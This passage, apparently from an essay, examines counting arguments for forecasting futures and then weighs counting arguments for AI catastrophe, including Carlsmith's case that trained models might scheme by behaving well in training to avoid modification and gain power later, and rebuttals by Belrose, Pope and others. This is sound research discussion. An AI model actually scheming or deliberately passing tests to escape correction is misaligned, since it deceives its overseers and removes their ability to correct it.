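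Suppose there are ten questions, each with one good and one bad answer, and the scale is the number of good answers. A future is moderate on that scale if it has four, five or six. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the number with exactly k good answers is

10! / (k! × (10 − k)!),

which is 210 for four, 252 for five and 210 for six. So 672 of the 1,024 combinations (65.6%) are moderate, and only two (0.2%) are all good or all bad.

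The counting argument is strongest in this case because it explains why most combinations fall near the middle. Good and bad answers tend to cancel, and the effect grows with the number of questions. With n questions, the share of good answers has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so with a hundred questions, 96% of the combinations have between 40 and 60 good answers. The example of particles in the two halves of a box gave the same figure because the arithmetic is the same.

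The answers cancel out only if the questions matter about equally. If one question, such as whether humans keep control of AI, counts for as much as the other nine together, just 20 of the 1,024 combinations score between 40% and 60% of the maximum. The rest cluster around 25% or 75%, depending on the answer to that question.

### The price of treating all combinations alike

Giving every combination equal weight also treats the answers as independent, so earlier answers can't inform predictions about later ones, as with Schwarz's ravens. The first four answers are all good in 64 of the 1,024 combinations, and the fifth is also good in 32 of those. Someone who has seen four good answers therefore still gives the fifth a 1/2 probability of being good.

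The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), rejected such a weighting because adopting it would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

Carnap considered objects that may or may not have some property. His preferred rule gives equal weight to each possible *number* of objects with the property, like the earlier count by number of survivors, and then divides that weight equally among the possible worlds with that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* works through a case with four objects, where each of the five possible numbers gets 1/5. A world in which all four objects are alike gets the full 1/5, while each of the six evenly split worlds gets only 1/30, so the rule favours uniform worlds from the start.

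Ten questions allow eleven possible numbers of good answers. If each number is equally likely, the probability of a moderate future falls from 65.6% to 3/11, or 27%, because three of the eleven are moderate. The probability that the answers are all good or all bad rises to 2/11, or 18%. But the forecaster can now learn from earlier answers. The probability that the first n answers are all good is 1/(n + 1), so after four good answers the probability that the fifth is good is (1/6)/(1/5) = 5/6. This follows Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (g + 1)/(s + 2) that the next answer is good after g good answers out of s. Huemer's assumption of a fixed but unknown chance led to the same formula.

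Carnap later described a family of weightings in which a number λ sets how slowly observations change expectations. For questions with two possible answers, if g of the s answers so far are good, the probability that the next is good is (g + λ/2)/(s + λ).

| λ | Four to six good | All good or all bad | Next answer good, after four out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (rule of succession) | 27% | 18% | 83% |
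| 10 | 49% | 2% | 64% |
| No limit (equal weight on combinations) | 66% | 0.2% | 50% |

Within this family, a forecaster who is prepared to learn more from early answers must start out less confident that the total will be moderate. Under the rule of succession, seeing two good and two bad answers raises the probability of a moderate total from 27% to 61%, but that increase comes from the evidence.

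None of this proves that λ should be 2. Carnap admitted that only the consequences of his rule justify it, not anything in its definition. The rule also treats all objects as interchangeable, which suits marbles from one bag better than a list that includes wars and medicines. A good answer about drug prices may be only weak evidence about elections. But a defender of equal weights has to claim that no answer is evidence about any other, which is a strong claim about the world to make while professing ignorance.

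Carnap also objected to Laplace's practice of giving every property a starting probability of 1/2, because some properties are narrower than others. If a good answer to each question requires three separate conditions to hold, it is one of eight possibilities, and a starting probability of 1/8 is as natural as 1/2. If the answers are independent, the probability of four to six good ones out of ten is then 2.7%, and most futures are mostly bad. The problem of how to divide the possibilities therefore arises again within each question.

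### One cause behind many answers

Suppose the answers all depend partly on whether researchers find a reliable way to make AI systems do what people want, and that success and failure are equally likely. Each answer is good with probability 0.9 if they succeed and 0.1 if they fail. Each answer still has a 50% chance of being good overall, so a forecaster who considers the questions one at a time notices no difference. But the probability of four to six good answers drops from 65.6% to 1.3%, and the probability that all ten answers agree rises from 0.2% to 35%.

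A formula shows how much correlation it takes. Let each of n factors have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

Var(average) = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) × rσ².

As n grows, the first term vanishes and the variance of the average tends to rσ². If r is zero, the variance tends to zero, as the counting argument requires. If r is 0.1, the variance never falls below a tenth of σ², so even a million questions reduce it no further than ten independent ones would. In the example with the common cause, r is 0.64, and no number of questions reduces the variance as much as two independent ones would.

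If a hospital, a bank and an army all build on the same AI model, one flaw in it can affect all three, so their failures may not be independent. Researchers could test for this by recording how often systems in different fields fail in the same month and comparing that with the rate expected if they were independent. If two systems each fail in 10% of months, independent failures would coincide in 1% of months. A figure near 10% would point to a shared cause, though it could be something other than the model, such as a power cut.

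The factors can also be negatively correlated, which strengthens the argument for a moderate outcome. If mass unemployment makes voters demand stricter safety rules, a bad result on one factor makes a good result on another more likely, and the total stays closer to the middle than it would if the factors were independent. But this reasoning relies on a claim about how politics works rather than on counting possible futures.

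### Factors that pull one another along

Factors can move together without any outside cause. The standard example is the Curie–Weiss model, a simplified magnet in which each atom points up or down and tends to follow the average of all the others. Let m be that average, with up as +1 and down as −1. For N atoms, the probability of any one arrangement is proportional to

exp(βNm²/2),

where β is the strength of the coupling. If β is zero, every arrangement has the same probability and the count decides everything. If β is large, lopsided arrangements get more weight.

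With 100 atoms, the arrangements that have exactly 50 atoms up outnumber those with 93 up by about 6 × 10¹⁸ to one. But if β is 1.5, finding 93 up is about 200,000 times more probable than finding 50 up. The balanced arrangements still have the highest entropy because they are the most numerous, but each one is so improbable that their greater number doesn't make up for it. Nothing in the model favours up over down, so a forecaster could be sure of a lopsided result without knowing its direction.

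The change sets in at a definite point. In a large magnet, m settles at a solution of

m = tanh(βm).

Up to β = 1, the only solution is zero, where the atoms are evenly split. Above 1, the even split becomes unstable and two new solutions appear, one on each side of zero. At β = 1.5 they are about ±0.86, which means 93% of the atoms point the same way.

AI agents can behave like these atoms. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions. They picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions, and asked it to choose again. For nine of the ten language models they tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed the magnet's formula, (1 + tanh βm)/2. They call β the majority force. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached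 full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For most of the models, the tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. All these models are now old. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-tested the result and attributed the limit to perception. The agents recognised a strong majority at every group size but had more trouble spotting a weak one in a longer list. If that is right, agents that read long lists accurately should be able to agree in much larger groups.

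If millions of AI agents come to choose suppliers, investments or software for people, we may learn little about what they will choose from the fact that most possible combinations of choices are mixed. The agents might all make the same choice, which would be extreme in its uniformity but not necessarily in its value, since the choice could be harmless.

Agreement alone does not show that agents influence one another. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had agents exchange written messages over several rounds. The agents usually converged, but where they ended up depended mainly on the topic and the models' built-in biases, and hardly at all on their initial opinions. That looks more like a common cause than mutual influence. Rerunning the same group with different starting opinions can separate the two explanations.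 If the agents follow the majority, their final opinion will change with the initial majority, but if they share a bias, they will end up in the same place each time.

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) estimated a "coupling gain" (how far an agent moves towards the opinions of others) for 15 models. When the others wrote in free text, models with a higher gain tended to move *less* towards the group. The pattern could be chance (p = 0.07), but it is a reason for caution about predicting a crowd's behaviour by adding up the influence of its members.

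### When factors multiply

The ten-question count also assumes that value adds up, so that a good answer is worth the same whatever the other answers are. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be closer to a product, in which one factor near zero makes the whole result small. A world of happy, free people who are all clones of one another might fall far short of the ideal, as might a world of diverse, happy people engineered to be drones. They give the example of a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02.

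Their toy model has N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected average is 0.5 for any N, but the expected product is 1/2ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five factors. If a future's score is the product of five factors, a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores about 0.48.

To compare this directly with the counting argument, suppose "moderate" means a score between 0.25 and 0.75. The average of five such factors falls in that range 95% of the time, while their product does so 1.4% of the time. The futures and their probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the rule for combining the factors differs. The gap is partly due to using a scale that runs up to 1, a score almost no future reaches. But even if the scale ends at 0.48, the product falls in the middle half of it only about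 6% of the time.

When factors are multiplied, high and low ones still average out on the logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. But a typical sum corresponds to a value near zero, so the typical future is close in value to extinction, which MacAskill and Moorhouse place at zero.

A common cause makes moderate outcomes less likely when factors add, but it can make them more likely when factors multiply. If the five multiplied factors always equal one another, the expected product rises from 1/32 to 1/6, and the chance of a moderate score rises from 1.4% to 19%. A forecaster who knows that factors are correlated, but not how they combine, can't tell which way to adjust.

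The model leaves out effort, which can make a narrow target probable, as in Forethought's aircraft example. It also doesn't prove that the factors should be multiplied to get the total value. MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplying them with cases such as a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's overall wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. Someone who thinks the person has lost one good thing among many will prefer to add the factors.

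The treatment of digital minds is one factor that might multiply with others rather than add to them. If such minds come to outnumber humans and their owners treat them as ordinary software, a free and prosperous human society might contain only a small part of the value it could have had. The evidence would partly be moral judgments, such as whether making digital minds happier matters as much when they have no freedom as when they do. Happiness and freedom add if it matters equally, and behave more like a product if it matters less without freedom. Some practical cases are easier to test. For example, the number of lives an AI-designed drug saves depends on how well it works multiplied by the share of patients who get it, and health records can supply both numbers.

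### Outcomes that nobody can undo

If one of the ten questions is whether humanity survives, a "no" overrides the other nine answers. Half of the 1,024 combinations then end in extinction, including 336 of the 672 that looked moderate. Those 336 looked moderate because they had good answers to some of the other questions, such as whether medicine is cheap or elections are fair.

Equal weighting doesn't settle how to count the impossible combinations, and that choice changes the probability of extinction by a factor of more than 250. If each one counts as a separate version of extinction, extinction has a probability of 50% and a moderate future 33%. If they all count as a single future, because the other nine questions have no answers when nobody is alive, there are 513 futures left. Extinction then has a probability of 0.2%, and a moderate future is back at 65%.

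Permanent outcomes also make the forecast depend on the date, as the previous section showed with a small yearly risk of extinction, and this remains true if a very good outcome can be permanent too. Suppose that in each decade a moderate world has a 2% chance of ending in a permanent catastrophe and a 3% chance of becoming a near-best future that is just as permanent. After a century, the probability that the world is still moderate is 60%. After a thousand years, it is 0.6%, while the probability of catastrophe is about 40% and that of a near-best future is about 60%. The number and variety of possible moderate futures don't affect these results. Someone who expects a moderate 2050 might therefore be right and still have no grounds for expecting a moderate future in the long run.

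Extinction is the clearest case of a permanent outcome, but a dictatorship that uses AI to detect every plot against it might also be permanent, or effectively so. Historians could study what ended past dictatorships, such as mutinies, popular uprisings or the death of the ruler, and ask which of these could still end one that uses AI this way. In countries that already use AI for surveillance, a steady fall in the number of successful protests would be a warning sign. The division of space may also be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first wave of settlement could claim essentially all the resources that will ever be within reach, so a mistake in dividing them might last.

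### Leads that grow by themselves

Some processes begin in balance and become lopsided because early success makes later success more likely. The simplest model is Pólya's urn. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

Although red and black start with equal chances, *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) notes that every possible share of added black balls is equally probable at every stage. After ten draws, 0 or 10 reds are each as likely as 5. The probability of four to six reds is 3/11, and after four reds out of four the probability of another is 5/6. These are the same numbers as Carnap's weighting gave for the ten questions. If the draws continue for ever, the share of red in the urn settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

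*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes how the economist W. Brian Arthur used such urns to explain market shares. If new customers choose between two equally good technologies with probabilities proportional to the number of existing owners of each, the result is Pólya's urn. If a large share brings a more than proportional advantage, for instance because big producers have lower costs, one technology ends up with the whole market. Which one wins depends on early chance events, and it may be the worse product.

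If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the *square* of its number of balls, ten draws all have the same colour with probability 60%, compared with 18% in the ordinary urn. The probability of drawing four to six reds in this urn is only 7%. For reinforcement of intermediate strength, *The three faces of entropy for complex systems* (2017) finds that random early events decide whether the process ends in a monopoly or behaves much like a series of independent draws.

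A small change to the rules can restore the balance. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of both colours, with more of the colour drawn. Pemantle points out that the share of red then always returns to 1/2 eventually, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. The return can be extremely slow, however. With 1,000 balls against one, the number of draws has to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰ before an early lead is expected to halve. A defender of moderation might hope that a similar correction, such as competition law or customers who dislike monopolies, protects the balance in AI, but it would have to be strong to matter within a human lifetime.

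The market for AI models may work like an urn of this kind, because users bring money and data that a developer can use to improve its next model. The scale here measures how evenly developers share the market, and a monopoly would not by itself make the future good or bad.

A single history of market shares could not show whether a developer keeps winning customers because of its early success or because its product was better all along. Pemantle explains that the draws from Pólya's urn have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose unknown bias was fixed in advance, with every bias equally likely. Researchers would need cases in which luck gave one developer an early advantage, such as a fire at a rival's data centre. If the advantage keeps growing after the rival has recovered, early success is leading to further success.

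### Long leads without any reinforcement

Even independent, equally weighted events can make a middling result improbable if the outcome depends on their order. Suppose Peter and Paul toss a fair coin 20 times. Peter gains a point for each head and Paul for each tail. Whoever has more points leads, and if a toss ties the score, the player who led before it keeps the lead for that toss.

Most people would guess that each player leads for about half of the game. According to LibreTexts' *Arc Sine Laws*, that is the least likely division, and the most likely is for one of them to lead throughout. Let u(n) be the probability of equal numbers of heads and tails in n tosses, with u(0) = 1. The probability that Peter leads for exactly 2k of 2m tosses is

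u(2k) × u(2m − 2k).

In 20 tosses, the probability that Peter leads from beginning to end is u(20), which *Probability of Long Leads* (Maclachlan, 2011) gives as 0.176. Paul has the same chance, so the probability that one of them leads throughout is 35%. The probability that each leads for ten tosses is u(10) × u(10), or 6%.

The reason is that a player who gets ahead early needs a run of bad luck to lose the lead, and a longer run the further ahead they are. Adding more tosses doesn't make an even split of the lead more likely. Futility Closet's *The Paradox of Goals* (2015) quotes William Feller's result that in 20,000 tosses, Peter is 88 times more likely to lead throughout than to lead for exactly half of the game. In a long game, the share of time that Peter leads follows the same curve as the standard measure for the logistic map, so the middle half of the range again gets only 1/3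 of the probability.

Every sequence of 20 tosses has the same probability, as the counting argument requires, and each toss is independent of the others. Between 8 and 12 heads come up in 74% of the sequences, but Peter is in the lead for between 8 and 12 tosses in only 18% of them. So even a forecaster who has a complete list of detailed futures and is justified in weighting them equally can't say whether the outcome will be moderate without specifying which feature of those futures matters.

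Time in the lead could matter a great deal in AI, because the country or company that stays ahead longest may get to set technical standards and write the rules that others later follow. A series of fair coin tosses would often produce a record in which one country dominates for twenty years, so such a record would not by itself show that the country had better policies or that its early lead helped it pull further ahead. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could measure the gap between the leaders every year. If only chance is at work, the size of the gap this year should not help predict whether it grows or shrinks next year. If being ahead makes further progress easier, wide gaps should tend to widen, and if followers catch up by copying, wide gaps should tend to close.

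## Counting arguments for AI catastrophe

People who expect AI to cause human extinction also count possibilities. They count the goals an AI might have, or the ways matter might be arranged, and point out that humans would survive under hardly any of them. If this count and the count of middling futures were both good guides to probability, extinction and a moderate outcome (here, one in which humanity survives with middling results) would each be nearly certain. The two outcomes exclude each other, so at least one count must be a poor guide. Critics of the pessimistic count have examined in some detail where it might fail.

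### Arrangements of matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the most sweeping version in a 2023 podcast interview. Yudkowsky suggested that people who claim to be very unsure about the future should regard most molecular configurations of the solar system as equally probable. Nearly all of those configurations lack humans, so someone that unsure should be nearly certain that humans will be gone. On this view, the skill lies in choosing the set of possibilities over which to maximise entropy.

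This extends the count of arrangements of Earth's atoms to the solar system. It would have given the same wrong forecast at any time since humans appeared. The maximum entropy rule doesn't require this mistake, because it has to fit the known facts, including that eight billion people are alive.

Yudkowsky used the example mainly to make people say what they are unsure about. Some people think that AI could be good or evil, so the odds are 50/50. Yudkowsky replied that one can be ignorant about a wider space of outcomes, in which good ones are a narrow range. The LessWrong commenter who counted survivors also answered a 50/50 claim by widening the space, but counting that way made extinction almost impossible.

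When the interviewer objected to equal weights for atomic configurations, Yudkowsky switched to a different set, the things an AI might try to maximise. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) uses both kinds of count, arguing that most goals a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) could have would be very bad for us, and that most states of the world it could try to bring about would be "incompatible with human life". This is a better argument than the bare count of arrangements because it includes a cause, an AI powerful enough to push matter into whatever state it prefers. A draft post on LessWrong, *[Public Draft v0.0] AGI*, also set out to show that ignorance about AGI implies near-certain doom, but only given the current balance between work on AI capabilities and work on safety, a condition that is also a claim about the process.

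Counting goals can give a different answer from counting states of the world. Suppose the world consists of ten switches, and people live only while the first three are on. People are alive in 128 of the 1,024 possible settings. If an AI's goal specifies all ten switches and all such goals are equally probable, the probability of survival is 12.5%. But a goal might specify only one switch, and the AI might leave the others as they are. There are 20 such goals, and if people are alive at the start, only three of them require turning off a switch that people need. If these goals are also equally probable, the probability of survival is 85%.

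The second figure assumes that the AI does not touch the other switches to achieve its goal. Pessimists usually deny this because of instrumental convergence, the idea that more power and resources help with almost any goal. An AI that cares only about switch seven might still turn off the first three to stop people from interfering. This argument may be right, but it relies on a claim about how capable AIs would plan, and without that claim the count of narrow goals predicts survival.

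### The space of possible goals

Counting possible goals grew out of a claim about what is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* traces how Yudkowsky's statements went further. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered all minds that a trillion bits could describe, and noted that a claim about all of them has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. By 2013 he was discussing a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", which would be unlikely to want anything that people value. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

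The size of the space supports only the first of these claims. Suppose a million bits describe a mind, and a mind is friendly if 20 particular bits have the right values. About one mind in a million is then friendly, and there are still 2⁹⁹⁹'⁹⁸⁰ friendly minds. If friendliness depended on a single bit, half of all minds would be friendly in a space of the same size. The chance that an AI is friendly therefore depends on how many bits friendliness takes and whether anything in the making of the AI sets them.

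Some defenders of counting accept this. In a LessWrong discussion in May 2026, one of them put the chance that a random neural network with superhuman intelligence is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. The estimate rose to about 20% for a network that starts from a model trained on large amounts of existing data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter made up the figures for illustration, but they show how little the final forecast might depend on the count.

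### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

The most careful counting argument for a dangerous outcome starts after much of this selection has happened. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether AI systems might behave well in training only to gain power later, and calls such systems schemers. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, in small steps that improve its score, or reward.

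Carlsmith compares the kinds of model that would get a high reward. If the reward is for collecting gold coins during a training episode, a model might:

- want gold coins in that episode, as its developers intended;
- want the reward itself;
- want something that almost always goes with the coins, such as round gold objects;
- want something that has nothing to do with the task, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collect coins so that its developers will not change it before it gets a chance to pursue paperclips.

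The first three kinds need fairly specific goals, but a schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training. According to the strict counting argument, this means that SGD will probably produce a schemer, other things equal.

Carlsmith does not rely on the strict version, because SGD might favour one whole class of model over another. This is like guessing where Bob ate without knowing which cuisine he likes. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, the probability that he ate Chinese food is 83% if each restaurant gets equal weight and 33% if each cuisine does, which is another case of partition dependence.

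The version that Carlsmith finds persuasive is the hazy counting argument. Carlsmith argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so scheming deserves "substantive weight" unless there is some reason to think that training won't select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal, but it still depends on how many goals would lead a model to scheme. A model could also fake good behaviour because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives that possibility no comparable weight because hardly any goals would lead to it.

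Both versions assume that the model has goals, understands that it is in training, and would gain by pretending. Scheming and catastrophe are also different outcomes, since a schemer might fail or get caught, and a model that doesn't scheme can still be dangerous.

Even a huge majority of schemers might not matter. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of SGD halved the share of schemers relative to the rest, 100 steps would make the odds even, and 120 would make non-schemers about a million times more probable. Training a large model may take more than a million steps. In general,

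odds after training = odds from the count × (probability that training keeps a schemer / probability that it keeps a non-schemer).

But if a schemer gets exactly the same reward as an honest model, and training responds to nothing else, the ratio in brackets is 1 however long training lasts. The dispute is therefore about whether training can select between the two. Carlsmith sees some hope here because a schemer has to work out how pleasing its trainers serves its real goal, and that extra effort could lower its reward.

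### The same count applied to memorisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network that generalises gives correct answers to new questions, so it must compute something fairly specific. A network that overfits has in effect memorised its training data and can give almost any answer to new questions. There are many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this argument training should produce networks that overfit.

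Belrose and Pope's example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 different functions (complete tables of questions and answers) get all 992 right. Almost none of these functions add correctly, but the network still learned to add. Belrose and Pope found that the share of these functions that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for standard software to compute. A calculation with logarithms puts it at roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

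The count also predicts that larger networks, which can compute more functions, should generalise worse. With suitable training settings, they usually generalise better.

Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing scores 50%, by rewarding them for mistakes on held-out examples. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data. Many of the bad networks had parameters close to those of the good one, so SGD had passed near them without ending up there.

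The strict counting argument for scheming fails if it assumes that SGD chooses at random among all functions that do well in training, because the same assumption would wrongly predict that networks usually overfit. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails too, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit, and by the same reasoning that would have justified giving overfitting substantive weight. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

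The failure of an argument for scheming is not enough to support that estimate, but Belrose and Pope also give some positive reasons. First, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that it could escape. Second, networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. The second reason has weakened since 2024, because many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Both reasons are claims about training and would need testing on each new kind of system.

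### How training supplies the weights

One way to explain why networks generalise is to count something else. The same function can come from many settings of a network's parameters, and SGD moves among settings, not among tables of answers. Suppose the parameters hold P bits and a function fixes only K of them. The other P − K bits can take any values, so 2^(P−K) settings compute that function, and its share of all settings is

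2^(P−K) / 2^P = 2^(−K).

This is the weight the simplicity rule gives a program of length K. For example, suppose that in a network with 20 bits, a general rule for addition fixes 8 bits and each of 1,000 memorised tables fixes all 20. A count of functions favours memorisation by 1,000 to 1. But the general rule leaves 12 bits free, so it has 2¹² = 4,096 settings, while the tables have 1,000 altogether. A count of settings therefore gives the general rule a probability of 80%. Real cases are far more lopsided. According to Belrose and Pope, specifying one arbitrary table of four-digit sums takes about 179 megabytes, while a program that adds is very short.

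Neither count shows what SGD will do. Carlsmith describes work by Chris Mingard and collaborators suggesting that, in some contexts, SGD behaves roughly like drawing random starting parameter settings until one does well on the training data. Where that holds, each function's weight is the share of random starting settings that compute it. Researchers can test the approximation on small networks, and if SGD departs from it, the weights change.

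Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting settings predicts generalisation without removing the worry about AI goals. "The goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and if the rest is left unspecified, the random bits that follow become the goal. If a helpful model needs 10 bits of machinery plus 6 to specify helpfulness, while a schemer needs 12 bits of machinery and can have any goal, schemers have 2⁴ = 16 times as many settings. If the machinery for scheming takes 17 bits instead, helpful models have twice as many settings as schemers.

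Storing arbitrary answers to millions of sums takes up a lot of a model's capacity and an arbitrary goal might take up very little, so a preference for simple functions could rule out the first and allow the second. But a schemer may save little capacity by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith estimates that a concept such as honesty uses at most a millionth of a very large model's capacity, and a schemer has to understand what its trainers want in any case. Byrnes also accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to think AI systems won't scheme.

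Byrnes's argument works best if a model has something like a goal slot, a part that holds its goal and can change without the rest changing. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce one, because a network trained as a whole for its task usually does better than one assembled from reusable modules. They think an AI learns patterns of behaviour, some of which people describe as goals. If so, even Huemer's rule, which allows equal weights only at the most basic level of explanation, would forbid equal weights on goals. Carlsmith replied that some goals do explain behaviour. A person buys a plane ticket because they want to be in New York, and an AI that plans this way has a goal in the same sense.

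Alex Turner, an AI researcher who has published theorems about power-seeking, also rejects the revised count. Turner agrees that the relevant question is how much of parameter space leads to scheming, but nobody can answer it yet, and some defenders of the argument admit that they don't understand that space well enough. Turner thinks that without an answer, counting provides roughly zero evidence that a model trained on text and then lightly adjusted to human preferences will become a schemer. Turner explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as independent agents. Such training is now routine, so the conclusion doesn't cover many of the systems that people worry about most.

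### Whether overfitting was a fair worry

Carlsmith accepted that the hazy argument would have given substantial weight to overfitting, but questioned whether that would have been a mistake. Before anyone had seen the results, many machine learning researchers reasonably feared overfitting, though they turned out to be wrong.

The reply returns to Bob, who now lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican and one Indian. The city also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob spent his free time last week playing golf. Counting leisure venues would have led us to guess the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this mistake should much change our guess that Bob ate Chinese food.

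Bob's golf trip should change our prediction somewhat. Suppose we start with even odds between two views: that his choices follow the number of venues, and that he is equally likely to choose any of the three types. The first view gives golf a probability of 9%, and the second gives it 33%. After the golf trip, the probability of the first view falls from 50% to 21%, and the probability that he chooses Chinese food falls from 62% to a still substantial 46%.

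The overfitting case is much stronger evidence than one golf trip. If SGD picked at random among all functions that fit the training data, the observed result would have had a probability with about 185 million zeros after the decimal point, which rules that idea out. But this doesn't discredit every other counting argument. Carlsmith challenges the critics to name a property that generalising networks share with honest models and that schemers lack. If the property is simplicity, someone still has to show that schemers aren't simple.

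Carlsmith also asks what should replace equal weights when there is nothing else to go on. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, most people would start by giving each resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000. That seems sensible, but people are natural units in a murder case, and nobody has found equally natural units for an AI's goals.

### A small target on any reasonable measure

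A defender of the pessimistic count can concede that there is no single correct measure but argue that the choice doesn't matter. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay claimed that on every measure that seems reasonable, an AI ends up caring about something other than what humans value. If so, the count of goals is more robust than the count of moderate futures, which depends heavily on the choice of scale.

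In the May 2026 discussion, a commenter similarly claimed that almost none of the many ways to describe the space of possible minds give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and pointed out that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably not give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that selects AI systems that don't kill us.

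Requiring a measure to be "reasonable" can also exclude too much. A measure that contains no information about people will give human-friendly goals a tiny share, but developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing and then reward behaviour that people like. A measure that describes this process has to contain a lot of information about people. The two sides disagree about whether it favours friendly goals or only friendly behaviour during training.

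Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, compared the problem to guessing what the surface of a distant Earth-sized planet looks like. We can be confident that its map doesn't match Earth's, because Earth's is only a tiny part of the space of possible maps. This holds even though planets don't form by random draws from that space and the only Earth-sized planet we know well is Earth itself. He thought the burden of proof should fall on anyone who expects AI to turn out fine by default.

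The comparison works for planets because no known process would copy Earth's coastlines onto another world. Developers, however, do try to copy human aims into AI systems, with uncertain success. The share of possible AI systems that would be acceptable also depends on how closely their aims must match ours. Very few planets have Earth's coastlines, but many more might have land and liquid water. Similarly, people may need an AI only to leave them alone.

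The other participant in that exchange objected that nobody understands the space of goals well enough to say that everything outside a small region ends in disaster, and thought Kokotajlo had assumed that goals are unlimited in scope by default. In the ten-switch world, such goals would specify every switch rather than just one. Kokotajlo agreed that much depended on this assumption and thought there was a good chance he was wrong about it.

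Experiments can show how training succeeds or fails. The discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay includes an example from a 2023 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Putting the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the corrected training data, but the AI learned to go for the coin. The same method may not work on a schemer, because a model that understands its situation can pass the extra tests on purpose.

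### The comparison with creationism

Gyges compares the pessimistic count to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, find that only a tiny fraction work (one figure is 1 in 10⁷⁷), and conclude that evolution could not have produced any. They wrongly treat evolution as a single random draw. Natural selection keeps what works at every generation, and working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so evolution could produce one by slightly changing the other.

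Gyges sees the same mistake in arguments about all possible minds. Developers start from human data and existing AI systems, make fairly small changes and study the results, so they only need to understand the part of the space of possible minds that they are working in. Gyges calls the pessimistic conclusion "doom of the gaps", after the creationist habit of attributing to God whatever science has not yet explained.

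The comparison shows that the size of a space proves little about a directed search. But SGD selects for reward, much as natural selection selects for reproduction. That explains why training produces capable systems, but it doesn't rule out schemers, because a successful schemer is capable too. Biologists have also observed working proteins, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence of either kind. It is also unclear whether developers' steps will stay small enough to study, which depends on how quickly AI improves.

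Gyges also considers counting the core of MIRI's position. But Yudkowsky has another argument, about the training process, that does not depend on the number of possible minds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans ended up wanting things like ice cream that have little to do with it. Yudkowsky said in the interview that someone who had watched ten thousand other species build AI would know where such training leads, but we have only this one rough example. One example is weak evidence, and SGD differs from evolution in many ways.

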